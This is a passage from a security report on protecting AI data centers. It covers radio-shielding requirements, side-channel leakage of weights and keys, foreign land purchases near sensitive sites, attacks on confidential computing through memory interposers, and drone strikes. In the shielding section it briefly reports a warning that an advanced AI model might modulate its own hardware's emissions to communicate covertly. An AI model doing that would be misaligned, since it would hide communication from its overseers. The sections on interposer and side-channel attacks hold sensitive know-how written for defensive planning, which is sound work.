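Design secrets, such as a list of a model's layers and their settings, are also small enough to leak quickly. ModelSpy suggests that an attacker may be able to get some of this information without installing software on the machine.

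### What the SL5 draft requires

TEMPEST is the US government name for standards that limit leakage through such emissions. The draft SL5 standard applies them to "Red Zones", areas that contain any system with network access to the protected models. The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form a continuous barrier with radio shielding. The draft bans wireless devices inside and allows windows only where safety codes demand them. It also requires dedicated power conditioning, so that nobody can use the power line to work out what the machines are doing.

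Machines that process the protected models also need shielded racks inside the shielded room. The racks must weaken signals by 100 decibels (dB) at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz, following a specification from the US National Security Agency. Thiergart and colleagues say this second layer provides a backup if the room's shielding fails and separates machines within the room. They also warn that an advanced AI model might learn to vary its own machine's emissions to communicate secretly.

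Decibels measure ratios on a logarithmic scale, where every 10 dB is a factor of ten in power:

decibels = 10 × log₁₀(power without the shield ÷ power with it)

A 100 dB shield reduces the signal's power by a factor of ten billion (10¹⁰). In open space, where power falls with the square of the distance, the same reduction would require moving √10¹⁰ = 100,000 times farther away. A receiver 1 meter from a shielded rack would therefore pick up as weak a signal as one 100 kilometers from the same rack unshielded.

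This comparison doesn't hold close to the source, and at low frequencies the entire site can count as close. A 1-kilohertz signal has a wavelength of 300 kilometers, so the square rule doesn't apply until tens of kilometers away. Closer than that, the signal power from a small magnetic source falls with roughly the sixth power of the distance. A 100 dB reduction is then equivalent to moving only 46 times farther away, such as from 1 meter to 46 meters.

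Thin metal is also much worse at blocking slow magnetic fields than radio waves. The magnetic transmitter in *Turning GPU into an FM Radio* still worked when the computer was inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio. The team's radio version reached 14 meters, but shielding can block its signal. A buyer should therefore ask which kind of field a rack's rating covers. MIRI cites tests in which some existing enclosures reached 100 dB of shielding from at least 100 megahertz to 10 gigahertz, but those frequencies are far above those of slow magnetic fields.

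The SL5 draft has a smaller gap at the top of the frequency range. Each electrical lane of an 800-gigabit optical transceiver carries about 50 billion symbols per second, so much of its signal lies above 10 gigahertz. A good rack would probably weaken these frequencies too, but the draft doesn't require it. Encrypting the traffic before it reaches the transceiver makes the gap much less important.

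### What still gets through

The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the highest possible speed of a noisy channel:

speed = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal power ÷ noise power)

Without a shield, a hidden transmitter with 1 megahertz of bandwidth and a signal 1,000 times stronger than the noise could send up to about 10 million bits per second. A 100-dB shield would make the signal ten million times weaker than the noise, and the limit would fall to about 0.14 bits per second. At that speed, sending a terabyte would take almost two million years, but sending a 256-bit key would take only half an hour.

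No real receiver works this well, and the attacker would still need to get the transmitter inside. But the example shows that a shield strong enough to make stealing weights hopeless may not protect a key.

Power conditioning has a similar limit, because a filter has to let through the 60-hertz current that runs the machines. MIRI notes that commercial TEMPEST filters typically also let through some signals in the kilohertz range. A training job that takes one second per step changes its power draw about once per second, which is far too slow for such a filter to remove. The large batteries that some sites use to smooth their power demand would hide this pattern better.

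Operators without shielding could mask the signal with radio noise or run dummy calculations alongside the real ones. Xiao and colleagues warn that noise strong enough to hide a GPU could disrupt nearby Wi-Fi, and that dummy calculations slow down the real work. Radio noise makes more sense inside a metal enclosure, which keeps most of it in.

### The cost of shielding

There seems to be no public estimate of what SL5 shielding would cost at a large site. MIRI estimates that the parts for its design would cost less than 1% of the price of the computers. That design puts a cheap sheet-metal enclosure around a group of eight racks, with jammers and sensors inside.

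But MIRI is addressing a different problem, in which inspectors check that a data center's owner is keeping an agreement about how to use AI. Its design allows leaks of a few thousand bits per second. At 5,000 bits per second, a model with 70 billion weights would take more than three years to leak, while a key would take a twentieth of a second. The 1% figure is therefore a reasonable guide to the cost of protecting weights, but not of meeting the SL5 draft.

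Better-shielded racks may still be affordable. A $100,000 enclosure would add only about 3% to the price of a $3 million rack of accelerators. Construction delays and daily maintenance are likely to be harder problems. Door seals wear out, and a shielded rack offers little protection while a technician has it open. At a site with 600,000 transceivers, where about 16 fail each day, technicians would often have racks open.

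Cooling is a problem because a shield can't have large openings. Air can pass through a metal honeycomb panel, whose narrow tubes block radio waves that are too long to fit through them. A tube four times as deep as it is wide can weaken such waves by more than 100 dB. The panels restrict airflow, so the fans have to work harder.

Liquid cooling makes this easier because less air has to pass through the shield. If a 130-kilowatt rack sheds 110 kilowatts into its coolant and 20 kilowatts into the air, and the air warms by 15°C, the fans need to move only about 1 cubic meter per second, compared with about 7 if the rack were cooled entirely by air. However, the coolant pipes also pass through the shield, and both the metal and the water can carry electrical signals. MIRI recommends electrically connecting the pipes to the enclosure wall.

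### How well defended AI hardware is today

IAPS, which drew on input from 21 experts, thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against side channels. This is a judgment rather than a measurement, but the experiments are consistent with it. IAPS adds that independent researchers have trouble checking because chipmakers keep their designs secret. When told of the *BarraCUDA* results, Nvidia acknowledged them and advised customers to prevent physical access. That advice protects chips in a locked data hall better than chips in a street camera, but it doesn't reduce the signals the chips leak.

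The lack of successful attacks in data centers is only weak evidence that they are safe, since academic researchers rarely get to point antennas at them. A state could buy the same accelerators and practice in private. But distance, noise and the number of machines would all make a real attack harder than the published experiments. Hacking a management controller would usually be easier.

Full SL5 shielding is therefore hard to justify now for most operators. They would gain more from keeping strangers away from the machines, changing keys often, and buying chips that disguise how they handle keys, for example by mixing the keys with random numbers. A company that expects to need SL5 should still plan for shielding before it builds, because adding a continuous metal barrier to a finished data hall would be slow and expensive.

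Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question how much the racks' shielding must weaken emissions, and suggest that a reduced specification might be enough. AI companies could help answer this by measuring emissions from a full rack of current accelerators beside the rack, outside the building and at the fence. If ordinary walls and distance already hide everything except the rhythm of the training steps, some sites may not need the second layer of shielding.

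## Neighbors, landowners and shared buildings

Many of the experiments described above required a long time close to the target. The attack on Nvidia's Jetson boards, for example, took 10 days of recording. Someone sitting in a parked van for 10 days would attract attention, but a company that owns the next lot can stay for years. It also has its own power supply, walls and roofs for antennas, and an ordinary reason for staff to come and go with boxes of electronics.

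What a lawful neighbor can do depends mainly on distance. From adjoining land, they can watch deliveries, photograph equipment and perhaps measure the site's power use. A tenant in the same building may get close enough for radio attacks, which have worked on single machines from a few meters away. Someone who can open a server can defeat protections meant to hide data even from its operator.

### The crypto mine near a missile base

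In June 2022, a group of companies called MineOne, whose ultimate owners were mostly Chinese nationals, bought about 12 acres in Cheyenne, Wyoming. The land is within a mile of Francis E. Warren Air Force Base, home to Minuteman III nuclear missiles. The seller was a local nonprofit that promotes economic development, according to *CFIUS Authority and History* (Lower, 2024), a research memo for the Wyoming legislature. MineOne turned the site into a bitcoin mine, a facility where specialized computers earn cryptocurrency by processing transactions.

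A bitcoin mine would make good cover for a listening post because people expect to see heavy power lines and thousands of computers there. It can also affect the local grid. MineOne's contract for this site and a second one in Cheyenne allowed up to 75 megawatts, while the whole city uses about 100 to 120, according to testimony in Cowboy State Daily's *Feds Cite National Security Concerns Over Wyo. Bitcoin Miners* (2023). Switching that much demand on and off could disturb the neighbors' supply, although a data center's batteries should cover short disturbances.

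MineOne soon fell out with its American partner, Bison Blockchain, which sued in March 2023. Bison alleged that Chinese nationals and temporary workers had replaced it as the mine's operator. It also said it had a copy of a 16-page report on the mine by Microsoft, which runs a data center nearby.

Neither MineOne nor the seller had notified the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the group of federal agencies that reviews foreign purchases for security risks, according to Morrison Foerster's *President Biden Orders Cryptocurrency Miner to Divest Property Near Missile Base*. CFIUS learned of the purchase from a public tip, reportedly from Microsoft. Courthouse News dates the tip to 2022. The New York Times reported that Microsoft warned the mine could be used to "pursue full-spectrum intelligence collection operations."

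Public accounts describe Microsoft's tip as a warning about the air base, and the president's order doesn't mention Microsoft. Microsoft's data center supports the Pentagon, according to *President Biden just shut down a Chinese crypto miner in Wyoming* (Rowe, 2024), and CoStar places Microsoft and the mine in the same 620-acre business park. The mine may have been a risk to the data center, but there is no public evidence that anyone targeted the data center.

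Distance would also have made it hard for a spy at the mine to read the data center's computations. The park would be about 1.6 kilometers across if it were square, while the radio attacks described earlier worked over a few meters. The spy would have learned more by watching the data center's deliveries.

On May 13, 2024, President Biden gave MineOne 120 days to sell the land and 90 days to remove its equipment. His order, *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Real Property of Cheyenne Leads* (Federal Register, 2024), says some of the equipment was foreign-made and "potentially capable of facilitating surveillance and espionage activities," but doesn't say anyone had used it that way. CFIUS had considered letting MineOne stay under agreed conditions but decided no such agreement would be effective and verifiable. That is plausible, because inspectors would have had to keep checking a building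 full of electronics for hidden receivers.

Four days before the order, the American bitcoin company CleanSpark announced a deal to buy both of MineOne's Cheyenne sites for $18.75 million. CleanSpark said it didn't know an order was coming. CFIUS had to approve CleanSpark as the new owner, according to *Former Chinese Crypto Mine Near Cheyenne Air Force Base Has New American Owner* (Jean, 2024). Stars and Stripes (2024) reports that the acquisition was made public in August.

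The government took 23 months after the purchase to order the sale, even though the land was next to a nuclear missile base and a large company had raised the alarm. An AI company should therefore track who buys or leases the land around its sites rather than assume the government will notice first.

### How CFIUS reviews land deals

The Treasury secretary chairs CFIUS. A full review has up to four steps:

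1. The buyer and seller file a notice, or the committee opens a case itself, perhaps after a tip.
2. The committee has 45 days to assess the threat from the buyer, the vulnerability of the site and the consequences for national security.
3. If concerns remain, it has another 45 days to investigate and can negotiate conditions with the buyer.
4. If it can't resolve the concerns, it can refer the case to the president, who has 15 days to decide.

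In 2018, Congress gave CFIUS power over land near sensitive sites. The committee works from a list of military installations, each with a zone that extends either 1 mile or 100 miles from its boundary. A circle with a 1-mile radius covers about 3 square miles, while a 100-mile radius covers about 31,000, roughly the area of South Carolina. The larger zones exclude most land in towns and cities, unless it is close to the installation.

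In November 2024, the Treasury added 40 installations with 1-mile zones and 19 with 100-mile zones to its list, according to the Trade Compliance Resource Hub. It also expanded the zones of eight others from 1 mile to 100 miles. The list now has 227 installations, according to Baird's *How the US is tightening restrictions on foreign crypto mining*.

Foreign buyers of land in these zones don't have to file with CFIUS. In 2023, the committee received only two full notices and three short declarations about real estate. It can review an unfiled purchase years later, but a spy may accept that risk, so the system depends heavily on tips.

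Presidents rarely have to act, partly because companies often abandon a deal once they expect to lose. Lower counts nine presidential orders in CFIUS cases up to June 2024, seven of them involving Chinese buyers. An order doesn't guarantee that the buyer will leave. In February 2026, the Justice Department sued two Chinese companies to enforce an order that they give up an American business, the first such lawsuit in a federal district court, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026).

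### No zone for a private AI data center

A private AI data center can't create its own CFIUS zone. If it is near a listed base, as Microsoft's is in Cheyenne, the base's zone may cover the land around it. Otherwise, a foreign company can generally buy an empty lot next door without giving CFIUS grounds for a review.

CFIUS has more power over foreign investment in the data center itself. ArentFox Schiff's *From Server Farms to Security Concerns* explains that CFIUS can review even some minority investments, for example if the business develops export-controlled technology or holds Americans' sensitive personal data. CFIUS can also review a foreign takeover of an existing American business next door. These powers apply regardless of zone but don't cover a plain purchase of vacant land.

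Data centers on government land may be easier to protect. In May 2025, President Trump ordered that AI data centers at Department of Energy sites be designated "critical defense facilities." The Treasury could probably add these sites to its list, because the 2018 law covers land near sensitive government facilities as well as military bases, but the designation alone doesn't create a zone. Congress would have to change the law to cover data centers on private land. A possible first step is the Data Infrastructure Risk Reduction Act, a bill introduced in May 2026 that would have CISA identify which data centers count as critical infrastructure.

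Spies could also use a public list of protected AI data centers to identify the most important sites. Operators can avoid this problem by buying the surrounding land themselves. If a site is a square 500 meters on each side and the land around it costs $50,000 an acre, a strip 100 meters wide would take about 57 acres and cost around $3 million, which is small compared with the billions a data center is worth. Extending the strip to a mile would take about 2,800 acres and cost $140 million. The narrow strip is much better value because it already puts neighbors well beyond the range of the published radio attacks.

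### Farmland disclosure and state laws

Many data centers stand on former farmland, which brings in a different federal law. The Agricultural Foreign Investment Disclosure Act of 1978 requires foreign owners of farmland to report their holdings to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), but doesn't stop them from buying. In June 2026, the department proposed much broader rules, which it planned to bring into effect in December. National Law Review's *Proposed USDA Rules Could Expand Reporting Requirements for Data Center Projects* (2026) describes the main changes:

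- Land would count as agricultural if anyone had farmed it in the past five years, whatever its current zoning.
- Owners would have to disclose foreign investors with a stake of 10% or more.
- Leases of a year or longer would count, as would easements, which are rights to run things like power lines or fiber across someone else's land.
- The department's homeland security office would compare the reports with CFIUS's work.

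The easement rule is the most useful for protecting data centers, because a spy with the right to dig a trench through a field may not need to own it. But the rules depend on honest reporting, and the maximum penalty is 25% of the property's value, or $500,000 for a $2 million field. That would worry a developer but not a state prepared to spend $1 billion on an operation.

At least 28 states restrict foreign ownership of land or critical infrastructure. Arkansas bars certain foreign parties from owning any part of a crypto mine or controlling a data center. A Florida law that took effect in July 2026 forbids public utilities from knowingly serving very large electricity users controlled by China or other listed countries. The Florida law would stop a large mine like MineOne's more reliably than a disclosure form would, but it would not stop someone from putting an antenna in the attic of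 a rented house.

The main objection to these laws is that they burden lawful buyers because of their nationality. Chinese citizens living in Florida made this argument against an earlier state law that limits land purchases and requires some foreign owners to register. In *Shen v. Commissioner*, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold the registration and affidavit rules, finding that they didn't conflict with CFIUS's powers.

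The objection is a good one even if the law is constitutional. Nearly all the people these laws affect have no connection to espionage, and an intelligence service can hire an American to sign the lease. MineOne bought its land through companies registered in Delaware and the British Virgin Islands. A rule requiring any buyer of land within a few hundred meters of a sensitive site to disclose its owners and funding would burden fewer innocent people and be more likely to expose a front company.

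### Sharing a building

Land rules don't apply to a neighbor who rents space inside the data center. In colocation, several companies keep their machines in one data center run by a third party. In *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, a September Lawfare commentary, Shah and Feldman (2026) warn that American and Chinese companies increasingly rent space in the same data centers. They say colocation accounts for more than 90% of public data centers and about a fifth of the world's computing capacity.

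The article makes its argument without an empirical study. It lists no shared sites and describes no case in which one tenant spied on another. Its two figures measure different things, so they don't show how much frontier AI work takes place in shared buildings. The worry is still reasonable. Data center companies rarely disclose their tenants and space is scarce, so tenants have little choice of neighbors.

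Shah and Feldman are mainly concerned about physical access. Local contractors swap servers constantly, and a tenant or technician who is often in the building could hide a device nearby or replace a component with an altered one. A tenant with a long lease could even try an attack that takes several years because of noise from other machines, although the model would be obsolete by the time the attack finished.

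A concrete wall between tenants doesn't rule out faster attacks, such as ModelSpy's radio recordings or measurements of a shared power supply. Both would be harder in a real data hall, but a tenant can test its equipment on its own servers first.

The landlord can be a bigger risk than the other tenants, because it controls the doors, cameras, power and cooling. C4ADS (2026) found that China Telecom, a state-owned company under US sanctions, claims it still operates data centers in the United States. An American AI company is unlikely to choose China Telecom knowingly, but a reseller could place it in one of China Telecom's data centers.

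To address parts of this problem, the Biden administration proposed in 2024 that cloud companies verify their customers' identities, and in January 2025 it issued a rule that would have kept some model weights on separate servers from other companies' data. Shah and Feldman consider both efforts effectively dead. They want regulators to set minimum standards for building access, staff screening and incoming hardware at sites with sensitive AI projects. They also suggest using CFIUS to block foreign ownership of data centers, and the Commerce Department's technology rules to keep out equipment from adversaries. Ownership limits would reduce the risk from landlords but not from other tenants, so the access standards are the more direct remedy.

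### Devices on the memory bus

Confidential computing is supposed to let a company run its software on someone else's server without trusting the owner. The processor creates a trusted execution environment, an area of memory that it encrypts with keys the server's operating system never has. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how Nvidia extends this protection to accelerators, covering model weights in the processor, in the accelerator's memory and on the links between them. Before sending the weights, the company uses attestation to check that the protection is on.

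In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks that break this protection with an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. It sits on the memory bus, the wires that carry data between the processor and memory.

| Attack | Server memory | Equipment cost | Protection broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 (older) | Under €50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
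| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 (current) | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

The Battering RAM attack changes the signals that tell a server's memory which location to use, so the attacker can reach protected areas. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed it with the University of Birmingham, says the attacker needs only brief access to the motherboard.

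In the other two attacks, the attacker only eavesdrops. This works because the encryption is deterministic, meaning the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. Suppose a memory location holds either "yes" or "no." An eavesdropper can't decrypt the value, but they can see when its encrypted form repeats. Once they learn what one encrypted value stands for, they can recognize it every time it appears there. Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue extended this idea to recover the secret key that an Intel processor uses for attestation.

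With that key, an attacker can forge an attestation for a machine that has no protection. *TEE.fail* also showed that an attacker can present an Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own. The attack did not read the accelerator's memory, and this kind of interposer would not fit there because HBM is inside the accelerator's package. But an attacker may not need to read that memory, because a customer who believes the forged attestation will send the weights, or the key that decrypts them, directly to the attacker.

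One version of the TEE.fail device fits in a briefcase. Earlier researchers had estimated that such equipment cost about $170,000. The attack is short enough to fit into an ordinary maintenance visit. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025) says it takes three minutes, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an engineer who works on these systems, says it takes about 15.

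However, the TEE.fail attacker also needs control of the server's operating system. A dishonest cloud operator already has that control and physical access, while a neighboring tenant would have to get into the rack and break into the server, perhaps through its BMC. These attacks are therefore a greater threat to companies that rent servers than to those that own them.

### Vendors' replies and later fixes

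The chipmakers don't dispute the results but say their products were never meant to stop this kind of physical attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix for TEE.fail, and AMD gave a similar answer to the KU Leuven team. Intel (2025) points to an integrity mode in its newer processors that can help against attacks like Battering RAM, but this mode doesn't stop an interposer that only reads memory traffic. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the encryption in existing processors with an update. Intel told Goodin that full protection would raise costs significantly. Nvidia also recommended physical controls.

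HD Moore, who ran the BMC survey, was surprised that Intel and AMD could treat physical access as out of scope "when it's the entire point." He is right about customers who use the technology because they don't trust the server's owner. The vendors' position is easier to defend for a company that runs its own guarded building, since the protection still works against many software attacks.

Later work has tried to prove where a server is or who owns it. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) uses a second security chip in the server. This chip carries a certificate from the cloud company, and the customer checks that the chip and the processor report the same startup measurements. If an attacker forwards an attestation from a machine elsewhere, the two reports shouldn't match. The team built the system on Google's cloud. The design assumes that the cloud company won't attack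 its own hardware.

Intel is developing a simpler method. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) proposes a signed statement that a particular server belongs to a named owner. A customer could then reject a server that belongs to a stranger, even if its attestation looks valid. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a company moderator posting as Benny_Intel says Intel has released the first version of a tool for this, which extracts the servers' identities.

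Both methods would help a customer who rents from a large cloud company and worries about impostors. But they would not detect an interposer that a bribed technician put into a genuine server, because the server's location and owner would still be correct.

### Cages, escorts and separate buildings

The remaining protection is to control who can touch the machines.

| Measure | What it prevents | What it can miss |
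|---|---|---|
| Locked cage around the racks | Access by other tenants and their contractors | Radio signals, shared power, the landlord's staff |
| Tenant screening | Leases to known companies of concern | Front companies, subtenants, later changes of ownership |
| Escorts for visitors | Unwatched work on the servers | A swap that the escort doesn't recognize |
| Sole-tenant building | All access by other tenants | The landlord, contractors, neighbors on adjoining land |

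A standard cage is made of wire mesh, which keeps people from reaching the equipment but isn't designed to block radio signals. The cage should extend below any raised floor and above any false ceiling so that people can't climb under or over it. A solid-walled room is better, and an AI company can also rent the racks on either side and leave them empty.

Screening should happen more than once, because a tenant may change owners or sublet its space. An AI company can ask for a contract that requires the landlord to disclose who owns nearby tenants and give notice of changes. The landlord may refuse, since it has usually promised the other tenants confidentiality too. A large customer could insist on these terms, but a small one may have to settle for a private room.

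Escorting technicians is fairly inexpensive. If a site replaces 16 transceivers a day and each visit takes half an hour, escorts would spend eight hours a day with technicians, or about one full-time shift. The escort needs to know what the technician is supposed to do, so the work order should list the parts and their serial numbers. Any unplanned opening of a server should trigger an inspection.

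Operators can also look for unexplained restarts, because a technician normally has to shut a server down to change its memory. KU Leuven says Battering RAM leaves no trace, but the shutdown to install its interposer would usually appear in the operator's records. This check would miss an interposer fitted before delivery, so buyers should also look under the memory modules of sampled servers when they arrive.

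A sole-tenant building has no neighboring tenants, and large training sites often occupy one already. A whole building would be wasteful for a company with 500 accelerators, which need only about 0.75 megawatts. A separate room with its own power conditioning and staff would give that company much of the benefit.

### Sites abroad

Outside the US, a locked cage offers little protection against the host government. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that governments may be able to legally compel companies to disclose data or change how they operate, and that a country with many American AI sites could use them as leverage in a dispute. It cites Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers as evidence of physical risk. The paper, which has funding from Google's philanthropic arm, sets out questions for later research and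 doesn't yet rank countries or types of work.

The physical attacks on confidential computing make legal compulsion more serious, because if a government can order a data center company to open a server, a $1,000 device may be enough to break the encryption. Goodin notes that it is unclear whether governments could force cloud companies to attack their own systems this way. The answer will differ between countries, and if the order is secret, the customer might not know about the attack.

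The nationality of a data center's operator can matter as much as the center's location. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compiles a dataset of 775 data centers outside the US, including each operator's national affiliation, and concludes that building a data center at home doesn't guarantee a country control over it if a foreign company runs it. The same reasoning applies to an American AI company abroad, which may have a landlord from one country, an operator from another and maintenance staff employed by a local contractor. Each of them can have access that the others don't know about.

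American rules offer little help, because CFIUS can't review a land purchase in Malaysia and Chinese companies can lawfully rent space there. Shah and Feldman report that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are investing billions of dollars in data centers across Southeast Asia, where American companies also want space. They advise companies with frontier AI systems to find out who their neighbors are before signing a lease.

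An AI company can also keep its master encryption keys in its home country and release only temporary ones to foreign sites, so that it can cut off a site if the landlord changes or the host government intervenes. This protects stored weights but not those already loaded into the accelerators, which someone with control of the building may be able to copy before the company reacts. Until operators can detect physical tampering more reliably, they should keep their most valuable models out of buildings they don't control, and use foreign shared sites for models whose theft they could tolerate.

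## Protecting a data center site from attack

Locked cages and escorts keep people from reaching a server unnoticed, but someone who wants to shut down the whole site may not need to enter the building, because the transformers, generators and chillers are usually outdoors.

### Detection, delay and response

Security engineers plan for this with a model that Sandia National Laboratories developed to protect nuclear sites. Sensors and cameras detect an attacker, barriers delay them, and guards respond. The guards can stop an attack only if:

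time the attacker still needs when the alarm sounds > time the guards need to arrive

Suppose an intruder wants to damage equipment inside a building, and guards arrive five minutes after an alarm. The times in the table are invented.

| Stage | Minutes needed | Minutes left after this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the fence | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Cross the yard | 1 | 6.5 |
| Break through the outer door | 3 | 3.5 |
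| Break through the inner door | 2 | 1.5 |
| Damage the equipment | 1.5 | 0 |

The guards arrive with 2.5 minutes to spare if a sensor on the fence raises the alarm, but 1.5 minutes too late if the first alarm comes when the outer door gives way. The operator could fix this with a stronger inner door, but a vibration sensor that reacts to the first blow on the outer door would be cheaper and gain three minutes. A taller fence would not help in this case, because slowing the attackers before the first alarm gives the guards no extra time to respond.

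Sensors also miss some intruders. If the fence sensor catches 80% of intruders and the yard camera catches 70%, at least one of them will catch an intruder 94% of the time (1 − 0.2 × 0.3). This assumes that they fail independently, which may not be true in thick fog. A perfect sensor on the inner door would add nothing to the 94%, because its alarm would come too late.

Outdoor equipment is much harder to protect. An intruder who needs only two minutes after crossing the fence will finish three minutes before the guards arrive, and someone who shoots from outside the fence faces no delay.

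### Why fences don't delay a drone

A drone flies over every barrier in the table, so the only delay is its flight time after detection:

warning time = detection distance ÷ speed

An attack drone flying at 180 kilometers per hour covers 3 kilometers per minute. If radar detects it 5 kilometers away, the site has 100 seconds. Guards who need five minutes to respond would have to detect it 15 kilometers away and would still need a way to stop it. A small quadcopter is slower, at perhaps 1 kilometer per minute, but harder to spot at a distance. Drone defenses therefore have to be in place and ready before the alarm.

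### What Gladstone's estimate rests on

After its November 2024 site visit, Gladstone concluded that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could stop a $2 billion facility for six months or more. That figure comes from interviews, and the published text omits the method. The former special forces operator who estimated the cost assumed that the attacker already had all the necessary parts. The published text doesn't specify whether the estimate includes scouting the site or training people, which could easily cost more than the equipment.

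Still, the figure would matter even if it were several times too low, because a $100,000 attack would be well within the budget that RAND assumes for a crime syndicate.

The investigation also reports one operator's view that simple, cheap additions could block the least expensive versions of the attack. Gladstone therefore wants people with experience of such operations to review new data centers at the design stage, when changes are cheap. It also suggests testing security on small prototypes, such as a group of eight GPUs, which could reveal flaws in the servers but not in the site's layout, such as a badly placed transformer.

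Gladstone found no consistent security framework for data centers. Operators mostly follow the requirements in their customers' contracts, so an AI company renting a site can ask for better physical protection without waiting for a new law.

### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centers

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones attacked Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain. The American Security Project calls this the first publicly confirmed military attack on AI-capable data centers. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon said drones "directly struck" two sites in the UAE and another landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water from the fire suppression systems caused further damage. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that banks, payment services and delivery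 apps across the region had outages.

| Date in 2026 | Event | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Drones damage two UAE sites and one in Bahrain | Amazon confirmed it |
| About March 24 | Nearby drone activity disrupts the Bahrain region again | Amazon confirmed the disruption but not direct damage |
| July 21 | Iran says cruise missiles destroyed the Bahrain site | No independent confirmation at the time |
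| September 15 | Amazon says it can't restore data held only in one UAE zone | Amazon's own statement |

The March 24 entry comes from Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026) and the July entry from TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). The Bahrain region had been offline for months by July, so no one could tell from its status whether the missiles had hit anything. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* later reported the missile strike as fact.

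In mid-September, more than six months after the first strike, the Bahrain region was still effectively offline and Amazon had given no date for its return, according to *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). The long outage makes Gladstone's recovery estimate more believable, but it provides little evidence about the cost of an attack. Iran used military weapons, struck more than once, and resumed fighting in July, which must have made repairs harder.

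### Attacks and warnings in the United States

Attacks in the United States have mostly involved the power grid. In December 2022, gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cut off power to tens of thousands of people. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) counted 163 direct physical attacks on the grid that year, 77% more than in 2021, according to *From Earth Liberation to Accelerationism*, a history of infrastructure terrorism. In a bulletin obtained by CNN (2023), DHS warned that extremists were sharing diagrams and instructions for further attacks.

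The clearest case involving a data center's power supply happened on June 21, 2026, at a substation in Mesa, Arizona, that supplies a nearby data center. Prosecutors accuse a 23-year-old man of trying to put a homemade bomb on a circuit breaker there (Corrado, 2026, *Man accused of causing explosion at Mesa SRP substation*). Focal News' *Mesa Man Indicted in SRP Substation Bombing That Caused $148K in Damage* (2026) reports that the explosion severely burned him and that he called 911 himself. He faces five felony charges, with a trial tentatively set for March 2027. Prosecutors have not given a motive, so it is unclear whether the data center was the target.

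Focal News mentions no outage at the data center, but one could have cost far more than the repairs. At $2 per accelerator-hour, an outage at a site with 200,000 accelerators would cost $400,000 an hour, so 22 minutes of downtime would cost as much as the damage in Mesa.

Other attackers have targeted people. In April 2026, someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councilor who had supported a data center, and investigators reportedly found a note reading "No Data Centers," according to the Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge*.

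Official warnings have been frequent but vague:

- Late in 2025, a Philadelphia police intelligence center wrote that domestic extremists were "likely interested in targeting" data centers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).
- In March 2026, DHS considered a large-scale physical attack unlikely but expected a persistent threat of targeted attacks by Iran and its proxies, according to ABC News' *Department of Homeland Security warns of potential attacks amid Iran operation* (2026).
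- The FBI warned police that Iran aspired to attack California with drones. Officials later stressed that the intelligence was unverified and that they knew of no specific plot, as Fortune (2026) reported.
- By April, the FBI was contacting data center operators more often about physical and digital threats, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Emerge as Vulnerable Targets* (2026).

Critics worry that such warnings could lead to surveillance of peaceful opponents, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’*. The Philadelphia center had monitored social media posts criticizing data centers, so the concern is reasonable. Treating every critic as a suspect would also be poor security, because nearly all the alerts would be false.

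The American Security Project expects attackers of American sites to be US residents more often than foreign agents, and the cases so far fit that view. Most American operators should therefore protect their outdoor equipment against one or two determined people before they worry about a foreign military.

### Site choice and distance from roads

An operator's first protection is the choice of site. Equipment set well back from public roads is harder to see or shoot at, and cameras have more time to spot someone approaching. The land in between also keeps foreign-owned neighbors at a distance.

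Distance alone adds little delay. A person running at 4 meters per second crosses 100 meters in 25 seconds, and a car does so in under 10. Barriers that stop vehicles protect a site better than another 100 meters of open ground, because they force attackers to approach on foot with only what they can carry.

The substation is often the weakest point because it may belong to the utility and stand outside the data center's fence. Utility substations usually have no staff on site. The operator can't build walls or post guards there without the utility's agreement, so it should negotiate these protections along with the power contract. A second supply line helps only if it comes from a different substation.

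### Who may stop a drone

US law treats a drone as an aircraft, so a data center owner who shoots one down may be committing a federal crime. Federal law also bans private companies from jamming a drone's radio link. Until December 2025, only certain federal agencies had clear authority to stop drones. That month's defense act extended the authority to state and local police with the right training.

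Private operators can still use cameras, microphones and licensed radar to detect drones. They can also receive the identification signal that most drones must broadcast, although an attacker would probably turn it off. If they detect a drone, they can call the police, but a quadcopter detected 2 kilometers away might arrive in two minutes. A call helps only if trained officers and their equipment are already nearby, and few police forces could station a team at every data center.

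Flight restrictions are a weaker protection. In 2016, Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration to create a process for owners of certain critical sites to request limits on drone flights. A restriction would not stop an attacker, but it would keep most hobbyists away, so guards could take the remaining drones more seriously.

### Protecting outdoor equipment

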